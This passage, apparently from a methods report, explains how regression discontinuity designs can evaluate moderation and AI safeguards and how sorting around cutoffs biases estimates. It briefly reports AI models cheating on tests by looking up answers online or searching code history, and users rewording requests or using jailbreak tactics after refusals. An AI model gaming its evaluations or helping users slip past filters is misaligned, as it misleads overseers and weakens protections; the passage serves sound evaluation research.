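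The result for hiding was also not significant, but it is much more informative. With 723,278 first-time offenders, the estimated change over 7 days was an increase of 0.007 interventions, and the interval excludes any reduction larger than 0.011. At the cutoff where Facebook applied it, hiding therefore had less than a tenth of deletion's effect on authors, if it had any. One plausible reason is that Facebook told authors about deletions but not about hiding. If so, the warning may account for most of deletion's effect, though this cutoff cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the deletion itself.

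Randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, give some support to the null result. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two trials with 100,000 users each. In the earlier trial, a comment could be hidden only after a member had reported it. Many people had read it by then, and views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. The later trial hid every post or comment with an automatic toxicity score of 0.70 or higher. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, yet members visited and posted as much as before, and wrote as many offensive posts. However, these trials randomised readers, so they test whether seeing less offensive content changes people, not what hiding content does to the person who wrote it.

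A comment just below the deletion cutoff was already above the hiding cutoff, so the 0.117 is the effect of deleting and warning instead of hiding. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues think it may understate the effect of deletion compared with doing nothing. Their null result for hiding suggests that the understatement is small, but they measured the effect of hiding on milder comments, and hiding might matter more for comments that Facebook was about to delete.

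The usual checks showed no problems. A density test found no jump in the number of comments at either cutoff, as expected, since commenters did not know their scores before posting. For the placebo test, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated all 48 estimates with outcomes from before the comment, and every interval included zero. For first-time offenders over 7 days, the placebo estimate was 0.013 interventions. They also varied the bandwidth around its optimal value for four of the estimates, and the results changed little.

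None of these checks can tell deterrence from rephrasing, because the outcome counts only the rule-breaking that Facebook caught.

### Flags for Wikipedia's volunteers

On Facebook, software acted on the score by itself, but many AI safeguards pass suspicious cases to a person. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) shows how strongly a flag can influence that person's decision on Wikipedia. The study used scores from ORES, a system that predicts how likely an edit is to damage an article. A tool called RCFilters turns the scores into coloured flags on the list of recent changes, with separate cutoffs for "maybe", "likely" and "very likely" damaging. Volunteers who switch the tool on see the flags and decide whether to revert (undo) an edit.

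The study covers 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020 and uses edits that scored within 0.03 of a cutoff, about 14 million of them at the lowest cutoff alone. An edit counted as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours. On the English edition, the estimated chance of a revert rose from under 6% to about 17% at the "maybe" cutoff, from about 25% to 47% at the "likely" cutoff, and from 73% to 80% at the "very likely" cutoff.

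These are very large jumps for edits of almost the same quality. They show that volunteers used the flags, but not whether the extra reverts were correct. The study also did not track what the people who made the edits did next. A developer whose staff review flagged conversations could use the same design to measure how much the flag affects their decisions.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues were mainly interested in fairness. Volunteers tend to distrust people who edit without an account, or whose account has no profile page, and a flag might direct their attention to the edit instead of the person. The estimated chances of a revert on each side of the cutoff were as follows:

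| Cutoff | Editors | Just below | Just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | Without an account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | With an account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | Without an account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | With an account | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging | With an account, no profile page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging | With an account and a profile page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

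At the "likely" cutoff, the flag shrank the gap between editors with and without accounts from 18 points to under 6, but at the "maybe" cutoff it widened the gap between editors with and without profile pages from less than 2 points to almost 11. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that volunteers may not have been treating people without profile pages unfairly in the first place, or that bias in the score explains the difference. The design can't show whether either explanation is right, because the cutoff assigns flags, not accounts or profile pages, and the groups may react differently for reasons nobody measured.

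The study also measured how often a third person reversed a revert, to find out whether flags led to unfair reverts. For editors without accounts, the share of reverts that were reversed fell slightly, from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely" cutoff and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the "very likely" one. This is weaker evidence than the revert rates. The share is calculated only from reverted edits, and the flag changed which edits were reverted, so the two sides of the cutoff are no longer comparable. The third person may also have seen the flag and hesitated to overrule it.

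Two details affect how much to trust the main results. Wikipedia's cutoffs changed over time and differed between editions, so TeBlunthuis and colleagues reconstructed them from server logs and used the score each edit received at the time. On some editions, bots automatically revert edits at the "very likely" cutoff, so the jump there combines the bots' effect with the flag's, and they have less confidence in it.

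They also question whether a moderation tool should use cutoffs at all, because nearly identical edits receive such different scrutiny. They point to Huggle, another Wikipedia tool, which sorts edits by how likely they are to be damaging. A sorted list may well be fairer, but it would also remove the jump that made the flags' effect measurable. An organisation that switched to one would need another way to evaluate it.

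### Subwords around rank K

Researchers studying safeguards applied in training have few models to compare, but they can study many small units inside a single model instead. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) did this in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, where the units were the pieces of text that language models read.

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser usually cuts it into subwords, which can be whole words such as "hello" or fragments such as "he" and "llo". Byte-pair encoding, a common method for building the vocabulary of subwords, starts with single characters. It repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text into a new subword, until it has added K subwords. The order in which it adds them is a ranking. If K is 32,000, the subword ranked 32,000th enters the vocabulary and the next one does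 not, though the two are about equally common. The rank is therefore a running variable with its cutoff at K, and the treatment is inclusion in the vocabulary.

The outcome is the logarithm of the probability that the trained model gives to the subword's characters, averaged over the places where they occur in a test text. When "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model predicts it in one step. Otherwise it has to predict "he" and then "llo". A perfect model would give the same probability either way. An untrained model that considers all $|V|$ subwords in its vocabulary equally likely would not, and the difference would be

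$$\log\frac{1}{|V|} - \log\frac{1}{|V|^2} = \log|V|,$$

or about 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000. The unit is the nat, which is what natural logarithms give, and a difference of one nat means that one probability is about 2.7 times the other.

Lesci and colleagues trained their own models and fitted lines to a window of 5,000 subwords around the cutoff. In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 just outside it, a difference of 2.88 nats, so inclusion made the same characters about 17 times as probable. The effect was about 1 nat with 850 million parameters and similar with 340 million, so it does not seem to fade steadily as models grow, but all of these models are tiny by current standards. In the 57-million model, the effect fell sharply early in training and then slowly grew again. The estimates were unstable with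 windows of fewer than 500 subwords and settled with at least 1,000 on each side.

A tokeniser's vocabulary is designed for efficiency, not safety, but the study is relevant because a single training run supplied thousands of treated and untreated units, and nobody had a motive to push a particular subword across the cutoff. The rank is a whole number, but it takes thousands of values, so it avoids the problem with ratings from 1 to 5. Interference is still possible because one subword can be part of another, so Lesci and colleagues excluded subwords contained in larger ones.

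### Documents that a filter removes from the training data

The same logic could apply to a safeguard that filters training data. Suppose a developer scores every document for information about weapons and removes those that score 0.50 or higher before training. The model then trains on documents just below the cutoff but not on similar documents just above it. After training, the developer asks the model questions about the contents of both groups. The questions should use new wording, because a model may recognise sentences from training without being able to use the information in them.

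Suppose the model answers 40% of the questions about documents just below the cutoff and 36% of those about documents just above it. The difference of four percentage points measures the effect of removing one more document while the rest of the filter stays as it is. If ten documents contain the same instructions and the filter removes five, the model can learn the instructions from the other five and will then answer questions about them equally well on both sides of the cutoff. The whole filter could still have a much larger effect if the highest-scoring documents contain facts that appear nowhere else. To measure that effect, the developer would have to train another model without the filter.

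Asking only about facts that appear in a single document would reduce the interference. It would also show whether removal works at all when no copies remain, which seems more useful to learn. The answer would still apply only to documents near the cutoff.

Outsiders could not do this study unless the developer kept the removed documents, or at least their scores and questions about them. Lesci and colleagues faced a similar problem because the developers of open models such as Pythia and OLMo typically do not publish which subwords came after the cutoff. The researchers had to build a ranking of 320,000 subwords, cut it at several points, and train new models.

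### Chatbot filters

No published study appears to have compared users on the two sides of a chatbot filter's cutoff. Recent work on refusals has measured other outcomes. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a survey experiment, found that people reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial answers, but these ratings don't show whether people try again after a refusal.

The closest study of real behaviour is by Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*. It relies on the fact that language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer an almost identical one in another. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after refusals and after answers in two public collections of chats, adjusting for the content of the prompt and a moderation score for its riskiness. Thirteen estimates, each for one model on one set of conversations,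 were precise enough to interpret. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

Whether someone keeps writing does not measure later misuse, but one set of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo gives some information about the users a safety team would worry about. When users wrote again after a refusal, 78% of their messages repeated or escalated the request, and 17.3% used tactics typical of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. After an answer, 4.6% of messages used such tactics. These are raw rates among people who kept writing, and people whose requests the model refuses probably differ from the rest, so the gap is not an estimate of the effect of refusals.

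Kireyev's method also works less well with strict safeguards. Llama 2 13B refused 68% of the risky prompts, often so predictably that too few comparable answers remained for a precise estimate. A score cutoff would avoid this problem, because regression discontinuity works best when the system always blocks above the cutoff and never below it.

A developer who wanted to make such a study possible would need to release the following for requests near the cutoff:

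| Data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The unrounded score at the time, the classifier version and the cutoff in force | To place each request on the correct side |
| What the service did, including reviewers' decisions and exemptions | To calculate how much the cutoff changes the chance of a block |
| A list of everything else that the same score triggers | To know which actions the estimate combines |
| A pseudonym for each user, with known links between accounts | To follow later behaviour and notice when people switch accounts |
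| The time of every request | To define the follow-up period and separate versions |
| Each user's later requests, scored by one unchanging detector | To measure misuse equally on both sides |
| The same measurements from before the request | To run placebo tests |

Pseudonymous user identifiers are easy to overlook, but they can change a study's conclusion. One of Kireyev's two collections has no user identifiers or timestamps. The other identifies users by a scrambled internet address, and allowing for repeat users made the standard error of its GPT-3.5 Turbo estimate 6.55 times as large. Without the identifiers, that estimate would have looked like a significant finding that refusals make people continue.

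The developer would not have to publish what people wrote, because scores and counts are enough for the main analysis. Kireyev released labels, scores and numerical summaries of prompts without the text. To avoid helping attackers, the developer could publish only each score's distance from the cutoff, and do so only after replacing the classifier. It could also let outside researchers work with its staff on data that never leave the company. The Facebook study was done in roughly this way, and one of its three authors worked for Meta. Readers would then have to trust the company's figures, whereas the Wikipedia study used a public edit history.

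Rare outcomes would be hard to study even with a generous data release. If one in 10,000 users went on to attempt something seriously dangerous, a sample as large as Facebook's 162,149 first-time offenders would contain about 16 of them.

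## What goes wrong when the evaluated party can adjust its score?

Facebook's commenters could not see their scores before they posted. A chatbot user, however, can infer from a refusal that the request probably scored at least 0.80, then change a few words and try again. Developers can run a safety test several times before they report a result, and some AI models find ways to score well on a test without doing the task. An evaluated party is the user, developer or model that a score is about, and in these examples each can influence the score that decides its treatment. If evaluated parties sort themselves onto the side of the cutoff they prefer, that side ends up with a surplus of cases, which economists call bunching.

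### Influence and precise control

Having some influence over the score does not ruin a regression discontinuity. Lee (2005), in *Randomized Experiments from Non-random Selection in U.S. House Elections*, a paper whose journal version appeared in 2008, explains why by splitting a score into two parts:

$$V = Z + e.$$

$Z$ depends on who the person is and what they do, and $e$ is chance. A student who wants a scholarship can raise $Z$ by studying, but $e$ depends on which questions come up and whether the student has a good day. If chance can put any student slightly above or slightly below the pass mark, who narrowly passes is as good as random, even if some of them worked hard. The design fails when $e$ disappears. Students who knew for certain which of their answers were right, and cared only about the scholarship, could stop working at exactly 70 correct answers. Those with 70 would then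 be a different kind of student from those with 69.

The same reasoning applies to users. Let some users be determined to misuse the chat service and the others casual. By Bayes' rule, the share of determined users among those who score $x$ is

$$P(\text{determined} \mid X = x) = \frac{f(x \mid \text{determined})\,P(\text{determined})}{f(x)}.$$

Here $f(x \mid \text{determined})$ is the density of determined users' scores at $x$, and $f(x)$ is the density for all users. If neither density jumps at 0.80, the share of determined users is the same just above the cutoff as just below it.

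Lee and Lemieux (2010), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Economics*, emphasise precise control over the score rather than manipulation in general, since somebody influences the score in nearly every application. Lee's example is election fraud. A party that can invalidate its opponents' ballots until 90% of the votes are in will win more often, but chance in the remaining 10% still affects close races, so narrow wins and narrow losses remain comparable. They stop being comparable if the party can wait for the final count and dispute ballots only when it would otherwise lose.

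A valid regression discontinuity estimate can still miss much of a cutoff's effect. Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026), in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, reanalyse an experiment in Malawi that offered some students about ten dollars for an exam result in the top 15%. Receiving the money, which is the effect a regression discontinuity measures, seems to have raised later test scores. But the existence of the target lowered them by more than twice as much, perhaps because it discouraged students who thought it out of reach. Separating the two effects required a control group without the offer and an assumption about how students would rank with and without it. For a chat filter, the estimate could be too low or too high. If knowing about the filter makes everyone write more carefully, for example, the jump at the 0.80 cutoff does not include this benefit, because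 it occurs on both sides.

### Counting the cases on each side

Suppose a safeguard has no effect. If nobody adjusts their wording, 1,000 users score just below the cutoff and 1,000 just above it. Each group contains 800 casual users, 20% of whom reoffend, and 200 determined users, all of whom reoffend. The reoffending rate is then 36% on both sides, and the analyst correctly finds no effect. Now suppose 100 of the determined users who would have scored just above the cutoff reword their requests to score just below it.

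| | Just below (no block) | Just above (block) |
|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 800 | 800 |
| Determined users | 300 | 100 |
| All users | 1,100 | 900 |
| Users who offend again | 460 (41.8%) | 260 (28.9%) |

The safeguard has no effect, but it now seems to cut reoffending by 12.9 percentage points because the people who avoided the block are the ones who were going to offend again.

The analyst cannot see which users are determined, but the counts look wrong. Without sorting, each of these 2,000 users would independently be about equally likely to fall on either side, and the number on one side would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2000}/2$, or 22.4. A count of 1,100 is 100 more than expected, or about 4.5 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in 100,000 tries.

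McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, turned this idea into the density test (the journal version came out in 2008). The analyst first draws a fine histogram of the scores in which no bar spans the cutoff. Next, the analyst smooths the heights of the bars with local linear regression, separately on each side, and reads off the density where each curve meets the cutoff. The statistic is the difference in logarithms,

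$$\theta = \ln f^{+} - \ln f^{-},$$

where $f^{+}$ is the density just above the cutoff and $f^{-}$ the density just below. In the example, $\theta$ is $\ln(900/1100)$, or −0.20. The test asks whether $\theta$ differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Unlike a placebo test, it needs no information about users' pasts, only the scores that the analyst must have anyway.

McCrary tried the test on two kinds of vote in the US House of Representatives. In roll-call votes, where party leaders can count heads and strike deals beforehand, it found strong evidence of sorting around the majority needed to pass a bill. In popular elections to the House it found none, as expected. The second result was already open to doubt, because Snyder had found in 2005 that incumbents won a disproportionate share of very close House races. McCrary's paper cites this work in a footnote. In 2011 other researchers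 also found sorting, and explained that earlier checks had missed it because they used data too far from the cutoff. The judgement that nobody in a setting could control the score precisely can therefore be wrong, even for an election with many thousands of voters.

Later versions of the test mostly differ in how they count. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* applies the coin-toss calculation itself in windows of different widths, which helps when the sorting occurs only in a narrow strip. *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics* (2018) proposes a similar test that works even if the density is not smooth. *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (2018) drops the histogram. According to Cattaneo and Titiunik, its method needs one bandwidth where McCrary's needs two, and it is more robust near the edge of the data, where the cutoff lies.

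Some filters use more than one score, for instance blocking a request only if its subject is dangerous and its tone is hostile. With two scores, the cutoff is a line on a plot instead of a single point. *Global Testing in Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) extends the density test to this case. The extended test reverses the sign of the comparison wherever the jump is negative, so a surplus on one stretch of the line cannot cancel a deficit on another.

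*Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016) warns that the usual manipulation tests can perform poorly on scores with few possible values. It instead checks whether the number of cases at the threshold fits a smooth pattern in the neighbouring values. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) proposes a test based on Benford's law, a regularity in the digits of many naturally occurring numbers. There is little reason to expect a classifier's scores, or a language model's ratings from 1 to 5, to follow that law, so a safety team would have to check that they do before relying on the result.

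### When the counts mislead

The density test is unreliable when few cases fall near the cutoff. If 11 cases fall just below it and 9 just above, the proportions are the same as in the example, but the imbalance is only 0.45 standard deviations. A fair coin tossed twenty times gives a split at least that uneven about 82% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 55–45 split at the usual 5% level, an analyst needs roughly 800 cases close to the cutoff. A large chat service has that many, but nobody studying frontier models does.

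The test also fails, at any sample size, when equal numbers of users move across the cutoff in opposite directions. Suppose 100 casual users raise their scores from just below the cutoff to just above, perhaps because they are curious about what sets off the filter and escalate until something does. The test finds nothing because there are now 1,000 users on each side. But the lower side has 700 casual and 300 determined users, while the upper side has 900 casual and 100 determined users. The overall reoffending rate is 44% on the lower side and 28% on the upper side, so the false benefit has grown to 16 points.

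Manipulation can pass the test even when the shifts don't cancel exactly. If only 60 casual users moved up, the counts would be 1,040 and 960, an imbalance of 1.8 standard deviations. That would pass at the 5% level, yet the estimate would show a false benefit of 14.7 points. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, and Lee and Lemieux thought such offsetting far-fetched in the studies they knew.

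Lee and Lemieux suggest looking for jumps in the number of people at the cutoff among those with the same known characteristics. This works well in the example with 100 casual users. Suppose 80% of determined users and 20% of casual users had a request flagged in the previous month. Among the flagged users, 380 fall below the cutoff and 260 above, an imbalance of 4.7 standard deviations. The method needs a record that correlates with intent, which new accounts don't have.

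The density test can also give a false alarm. McCrary imagines teachers who give bonus points to a random selection of the students who barely failed. The density jumps at the pass mark, but the students on either side are still comparable. A bug that lowered the score of every tenth request just above 0.80 would do the same to the chat service. The counts would be 1,100 and 900 again, but reoffending would be 36% on both sides. A significant density test is therefore a reason to find out who moved and why. An analyst who can't find out can only try to put bounds on the error.

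### Users who rephrase

Most users don't know enough to place a request just below 0.80 on purpose. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues considered the possibility of such manipulation on Facebook and did not find it credible.

But *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Ishihara and Sawada, 2020) shows that the design can fail even if no user has that knowledge. In its example, students may retake an exam only if they fail. Some of those who retake it pass and so leave the failing group, though none is sure to, while those who passed the first time all stay in the passing group. Ishihara and Sawada call this a precise decision, because students retake the exam based on which side of the pass mark their first score fell, even though they cannot choose their new score.

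Rewording after a block fits this description closely. Suppose again that there are 1,000 users on each side of the cutoff, and that all 200 determined users whom the filter blocked try a new wording without knowing how it will score. If half of the new requests land just below the cutoff and half just above, counting each user's latest request puts 300 determined users below and 100 above. These are the same numbers as in the table, and they produce the same false benefit of 12.9 points even though no user aimed for a particular score.

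An analyst can avoid this bias by using only each user's first request near the cutoff and ignoring the rewordings. That gives 200 determined users on each side and the correct answer of no effect. The Facebook study used each user's first comment near a cutoff, which probably protected it better than the argument that users did not know their scores. For a chat service, the request needs to be the person's first, not just the account's first, because someone who opens a new account after a block will start it with a request they have already reworded. Experienced users may also have learned months ago which phrases get through.

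Ishihara and Sawada prove that if all precise control and all precise decisions push people towards the same side, a continuous density means that no harmful sorting has occurred. That condition is plausible for a filter, since few people want to be blocked. They think the density test deserves more weight than placebo tests for this purpose, and advise against running many placebo tests, which can obscure its result. The proof concerns the true density, so a test on a limited sample can still miss a jump.

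Analysts can create a similar problem themselves if they drop more cases from one side of the cutoff than the other. Ishihara and Sawada reanalyse a study of Romanian students who narrowly won or missed a place at a better school. The outcome was a later exam grade. Students who never sat the exam had no grade, and those who missed out on the better school may have been more likely to skip it. The original conclusions held up for selective schools, where students nearly always sat the exam, but not for towns with only two schools.

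A chat service would make the same mistake if it studied only users who came back. If 100 of the 200 determined users whom the filter blocked left for a competitor and the analyst dropped them, the reoffending rate would be 36% among users below the cutoff and 28.9% among those above it. The filter would falsely appear to reduce reoffending by about seven percentage points.

### Developers who test again

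Chance plays no part in some developers' scores. McCrary gives the example of a US civil rights law that covers only firms with at least 15 employees, so an owner who wants to avoid it can stop hiring at 14. A developer has much the same control over how much computing power it uses to train a model, and some laws apply only above a set amount.

Test results vary from run to run. If a rule requires an outside audit before release for any model that scores below 70 on a safety test, a model whose true score is 68 should be audited. But if its results scatter around 68 with a standard deviation of 3, it has a 25% chance of reaching 70 in a single run and a 77% chance of doing so at least once in five. A developer that reports the best of five runs will therefore often avoid the audit.

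A developer that always runs the test five times and reports the highest result need not bias the estimate, though regulators would rightly object. The highest result is still partly luck, and it is no more likely to fall just above the pass mark of 70 than just below it. Lee would call this influence. Developers who stop as soon as they pass do bias the estimate, because they decide whether to run the test again by looking at which side of the pass mark they are on.

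Suppose every model has a true score of 68 and the cutoff is 70. Half of the developers report their first result. The other half retest until they pass and, if they fail five times, report their best score. These retesters then make up 75% of the developers just above the cutoff but only 61% of those just below. Suppose also that their models cause a serious incident 30% of the time, compared with 10% for the others, and that audits have no effect. The incident rate is then 25.0% among the unaudited models just above the cutoff and 22.2% among the audited ones just below, so the audits appear to prevent almost three incidents per hundred models.

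Under these assumptions, about 61% of the models near the cutoff would be just above it. With a few hundred models, a density test would probably detect this imbalance. With twenty, the expected split is about 12 to 8, which is less than one standard deviation from an even split.

The developer's own records contain every run, so an analyst who had them could tell whether the developer chose its reported score from several runs. If a rule required developers to report all results in order, or to announce the number of runs beforehand, the analyst could use the first result. This works only if the developer cannot run the same test in private first.

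### Models and the rules for scoring them

A model can raise its own score in ways its testers did not intend. NIST, the US government's standards institute, collected examples in late 2025. The testing company Scale AI caught models looking up test answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked a website that hosted many such tests. On a popular programming test, models searched the project's history for information about later versions of the code. NIST counts such cases as cheating whether or not the model should have known better, because either way the score no longer measures what the testers wanted. It adds that loopholes disadvantage models that keep to the intended task.

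Cheating like this raises a model's score regardless of where the cutoff is. Unless the model knows the cutoff and stops just past it, it influences its score without precisely controlling it, and a comparison at the cutoff can remain valid. The models in that comparison share a score but may differ widely in ability. Models can also score below their ability.

A more immediate danger is that people decide how to score the results after seeing them. Suppose testers estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The model cheats on some tasks. Its time horizon is 10 hours if the testers count those attempts as failures, 60 hours if they leave them out, and 200 hours if they count them as successes.

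If a law required extra safeguards for every model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more, this model would be exempt at 10 hours but covered at the two higher figures. Although chance affected the model's performance, a developer that chooses the scoring rule after seeing the figures has precise control over which side of the cutoff its model falls on. A regulator who wants the model restricted has the same control if it chooses the rule then. Fixing the rule before the first run would prevent this, but it would not show which rule best measures ability, which a law with such a cutoff would also need to settle.

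### Scores that the safeguard itself changes

A safeguard itself can also change the running variable. Services often score the same person many times, and a warning after one score may change the next. An analyst who wants a single score for each user might take the highest one of the month, because it shows correctly whether the user ever reached the cutoff and received a warning. Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, shows that using the highest score can give the wrong answer even when nobody tries to influence their score.

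Hait has hospitals in mind, where software scores patients repeatedly and alerts staff when a score reaches a threshold. In his model each patient has two assessments. $X$ is the first score, $Z$ is what the second score would be without an earlier alert, and $K$ is the amount by which an alert lowers it. With $A$ equal to 1 if the first score triggers an alert and 0 otherwise, the highest recorded score is

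$$M = \max(X,\; Z - KA).$$

Patients just below the threshold have had no alert, so alerts have not affected either of their scores. Some patients just above it had a first score that triggered an alert, and their second score would have been much higher without it. The alert lowered their second score, so their highest recorded score is the first one, which is close to the threshold although they are sicker than it suggests. For other patients $K$ is negative, because staff who watch a patient more closely record more bad signs. This raises their second score and moves them out of the group near the threshold.

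In Hait's main example, the alert lowers the second score of half the patients and raises that of the other half by the same amount. As many patients join the group just above the threshold as leave it, so the density is continuous and a density test detects nothing. Yet without alerts, 35% of the patients just below the threshold would have a bad outcome, compared with 40% of those just above. The alert reduces the risk by four percentage points, so 36% of the patients just above the threshold have a bad outcome. An analyst who compares 36% with 35% will wrongly conclude that the alert does slight harm. An alert with no effect would seem to raise the risk by five points.

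More data and better software do not solve this. In simulations with 20,000 patients and an alert that did nothing, the standard analysis found a significant effect in 30.7% of runs, instead of the expected 5%. Halving the bandwidth lowered the rate to 18.0%, but only because the estimates became noisier, and their average stayed near five points.

Hait proposes using the first score, which no alert can have changed. The design becomes fuzzy, since some patients who start below the threshold get an alert later. In the example, crossing the threshold at the first assessment raises the chance of an alert from 50% to 100% and lowers the risk of a bad outcome by two percentage points. Dividing −2 by 0.5 gives the true effect of −4 percentage points. The simulated estimates averaged −3.91, but their standard error was about twice that of the analysis that used the highest score.

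The remedy works only if an early alert has the same effect as a late one. Otherwise the estimate mixes the benefit of an alert with the benefit of getting it sooner. Hait's evidence comes entirely from mathematics and simulation, and he has not shown that alerts move scores in both directions in any real hospital. If they move scores in only one direction, a continuous density does rule out this bias in his model.

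A chat service has reason to expect warnings to move scores in both directions. A warning may make some users more careful, which lowers their later scores, while closer monitoring of warned accounts means the classifier scores more of their messages, which raises their highest score. The service should therefore record when it calculated each score and when it sent each warning, so that an analyst can find each user's first score from before any warning. The condition about timing may be harder to meet. A warning in a user's first week, before they have formed any habits, could easily work better than the same warning a month later.

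## How can estimates be protected from adjusted scores?

An analyst who finds sorting can still use the data, because the counts that reveal it also limit how wrong the estimate can be. In the earlier example, rewording left 1,100 users just below the cutoff of 0.80 and 900 just above it, and a filter with no effect seemed to cut reoffending by 12.9 percentage points. Gerard, Rokkanen and Rothe (2020), in *Bounds on treatment effects in regression discontinuity designs*, show how to replace such an estimate with a range.

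### A range from the counts

Their method assumes that there are two kinds of people near a cutoff. Some always end up on the side they prefer. Everyone else behaves as an ordinary regression discontinuity requires, and is equally common just above and just below the cutoff. Any surplus on the favoured side must therefore consist of people who always end up there. If $f_{\text{fav}}$ is the density of cases on the favoured side of the cutoff and $f_{\text{other}}$ the density on the other side, their share on the favoured side is

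$$s = 1 - \frac{f_{\text{other}}}{f_{\text{fav}}} = 1 - \frac{900}{1100} = 18.2\%.$$

Of the 1,100 users, 200 would reword a blocked request, but only 100 of them actually reworded one to get a score below 0.80. The other 100 already scored below 0.80 with their first wording.

The analyst can't tell which users are sorters, so the method calculates bounds from the two extremes. Of the 1,100 users below the cutoff, 460 reoffended. If all 200 sorters reoffended, so did 260 of the remaining 900 users, or 28.9%. If no sorters reoffended, 460 of the remaining 900 did, or 51.1%. Above the cutoff the rate is 28.9%, so the effect of a block lies between −22.2 percentage points and 0. The true effect, 0, is at the upper end of the range because every sorter in the example was a determined user who reoffended.

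Gerard and colleagues present the method for programmes that people want to join, where the surplus is on the treated side. With a filter, the surplus is on the untreated side, but the arithmetic is the same. The range applies only to users who don't sort. Sorters are never blocked, so the data can't show how a block would affect them, and they may be the people a safety team worries about most.

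Records from before the request can narrow the range. Suppose again that 80% of determined users and 20% of casual users had a request flagged in the previous month, and that within each type the flag doesn't predict who will reoffend. The counts then imply that sorters make up 40% of flagged users below the cutoff (160 of 400) and under 6% of the rest (40 of 700). Only 128 of those 400 flagged users did not reoffend, so at least 32 of the 160 flagged sorters must have reoffended. Trimming each group separately raises the lower end of the range from −22.2 to −18.7 points.

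The choice of outcome matters even more. Gerard and colleagues applied their method to unemployment insurance in Brazil, where laid-off workers qualified for benefits only if at least 16 months had passed since the layoff for which they last drew them. Workers and employers can influence the date of a layoff, and the researchers estimated from the counts that 6.4% of workers just past the cutoff were sorters. When they measured days without a formal job over six months, the ordinary estimate was that eligibility added 29.4 days, with a range of 26.4 to 38.7. Over 24 months, the ordinary estimate was 61.9 days, with a range of 31.4 to 80.9. The range is wider over 24 months because some workers stay out of formal work for a very long time, and the estimate depends heavily on whether the sorters are among them.

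A chat service that counted each user's later flagged requests would have the same problem, since a few users might send hundreds. Measuring whether a user reoffends at all, or capping the count at five, should give a narrower range.

The method assumes that users sort in only one direction. In the earlier example, where 100 determined users moved down and 100 casual users moved up, the counts are equal, so the estimated share of sorters is zero and the range shrinks to a single wrong estimate of −16 points. If only 60 casual users move up, the counts are 1,040 below the cutoff and 960 above it, and the range runs from −18.3 to −10.0 points, which still excludes the true effect of zero. An analyst therefore needs a reason to believe that nobody near the cutoff wants to be blocked. Users who probe the filter out of curiosity would be a reason to doubt this.

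Gerard and colleagues recommend reporting the range whether or not a density test detects a jump. In the Brazilian data, the confidence interval doubled in width when they assumed that 2.5% of workers past the cutoff were sorters rather than none. Researchers who think sorting is unlikely can instead report how much of it would overturn their finding. Leaving chance error aside, the apparent benefit in the chat example disappears only if sorters make up the full 18.2%.

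### Leaving out the nearest cases

A more common repair is the "donut" design, which drops the cases closest to the cutoff and fits the two lines to the rest. Researchers do this because, as Cattaneo and Titiunik explain, sorting might occur only among cases very near the cutoff.

In *Donut Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Noack and Rothe (2023) show the effect of leaving out observations near the cutoff, using data on 202,071 newborns who weighed around 1,500 grams, the weight below which hospitals often give extra care. The ordinary estimate showed a jump in one-year mortality of 0.95 percentage points at the cutoff, with a standard error of 0.22. But unusually many weights were recorded as exactly 1,500 grams or as 1,503 grams (53 ounces), and hospitals that round their measurements may differ from those that don't. When Noack and Rothe left out the babies within 3 grams of the cutoff,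 the jump fell to 0.16 points, with a standard error of 0.28.

The donut discards the observations nearest the cutoff, which are the most useful because the design estimates the effect there. Noack and Rothe calculate that leaving out the nearest tenth of the bandwidth on each side raises the bias by 41% to 63% and the variance by 53% to 61%, depending on the kernel. Trimming the same width from the outer edges of the window would reduce the bias by 19% and raise the variance by about 11%. A difference between the donut estimate and the ordinary one is therefore not in itself evidence of sorting. Noack and Rothe derive a test of whether the two estimates, which share most of their data, differ by more than chance and curvature would explain.

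The donut removes the effect of sorting only if everyone who moved started inside the hole. How far people will move depends on what they gain and lose by moving, which computer scientists study as strategic classification. In the basic model, someone publishes a decision rule, and people change their features if they would gain more from a better decision than they would lose by changing. Suppose a determined user gains 5 units by avoiding a block and loses 1 unit for each 0.01 they lower the score, because vaguer wording gets a less useful answer. A user whose natural wording scores 0.83 will rephrase it, and one whose wording scores 0.90 won't. Those who rephrase stop just below 0.80, since going further would make the answer less useful and gain them nothing.

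The surplus then sits beside the cutoff, but the users in it had original scores as high as 0.85. A donut with a hole from 0.78 to 0.82 removes the surplus but leaves the shortage between 0.82 and 0.85. If half of the determined users in that range know how to reword a request, the reoffending rate there is 28.9%, compared with 36% below the hole, where nobody moved. In a window from 0.75 to 0.85, the useless filter would still appear to stop about 7 in every hundred users from reoffending. Extending the hole to 0.85 would remove this error, but the analyst would then have to extend the lines across a wide gap.

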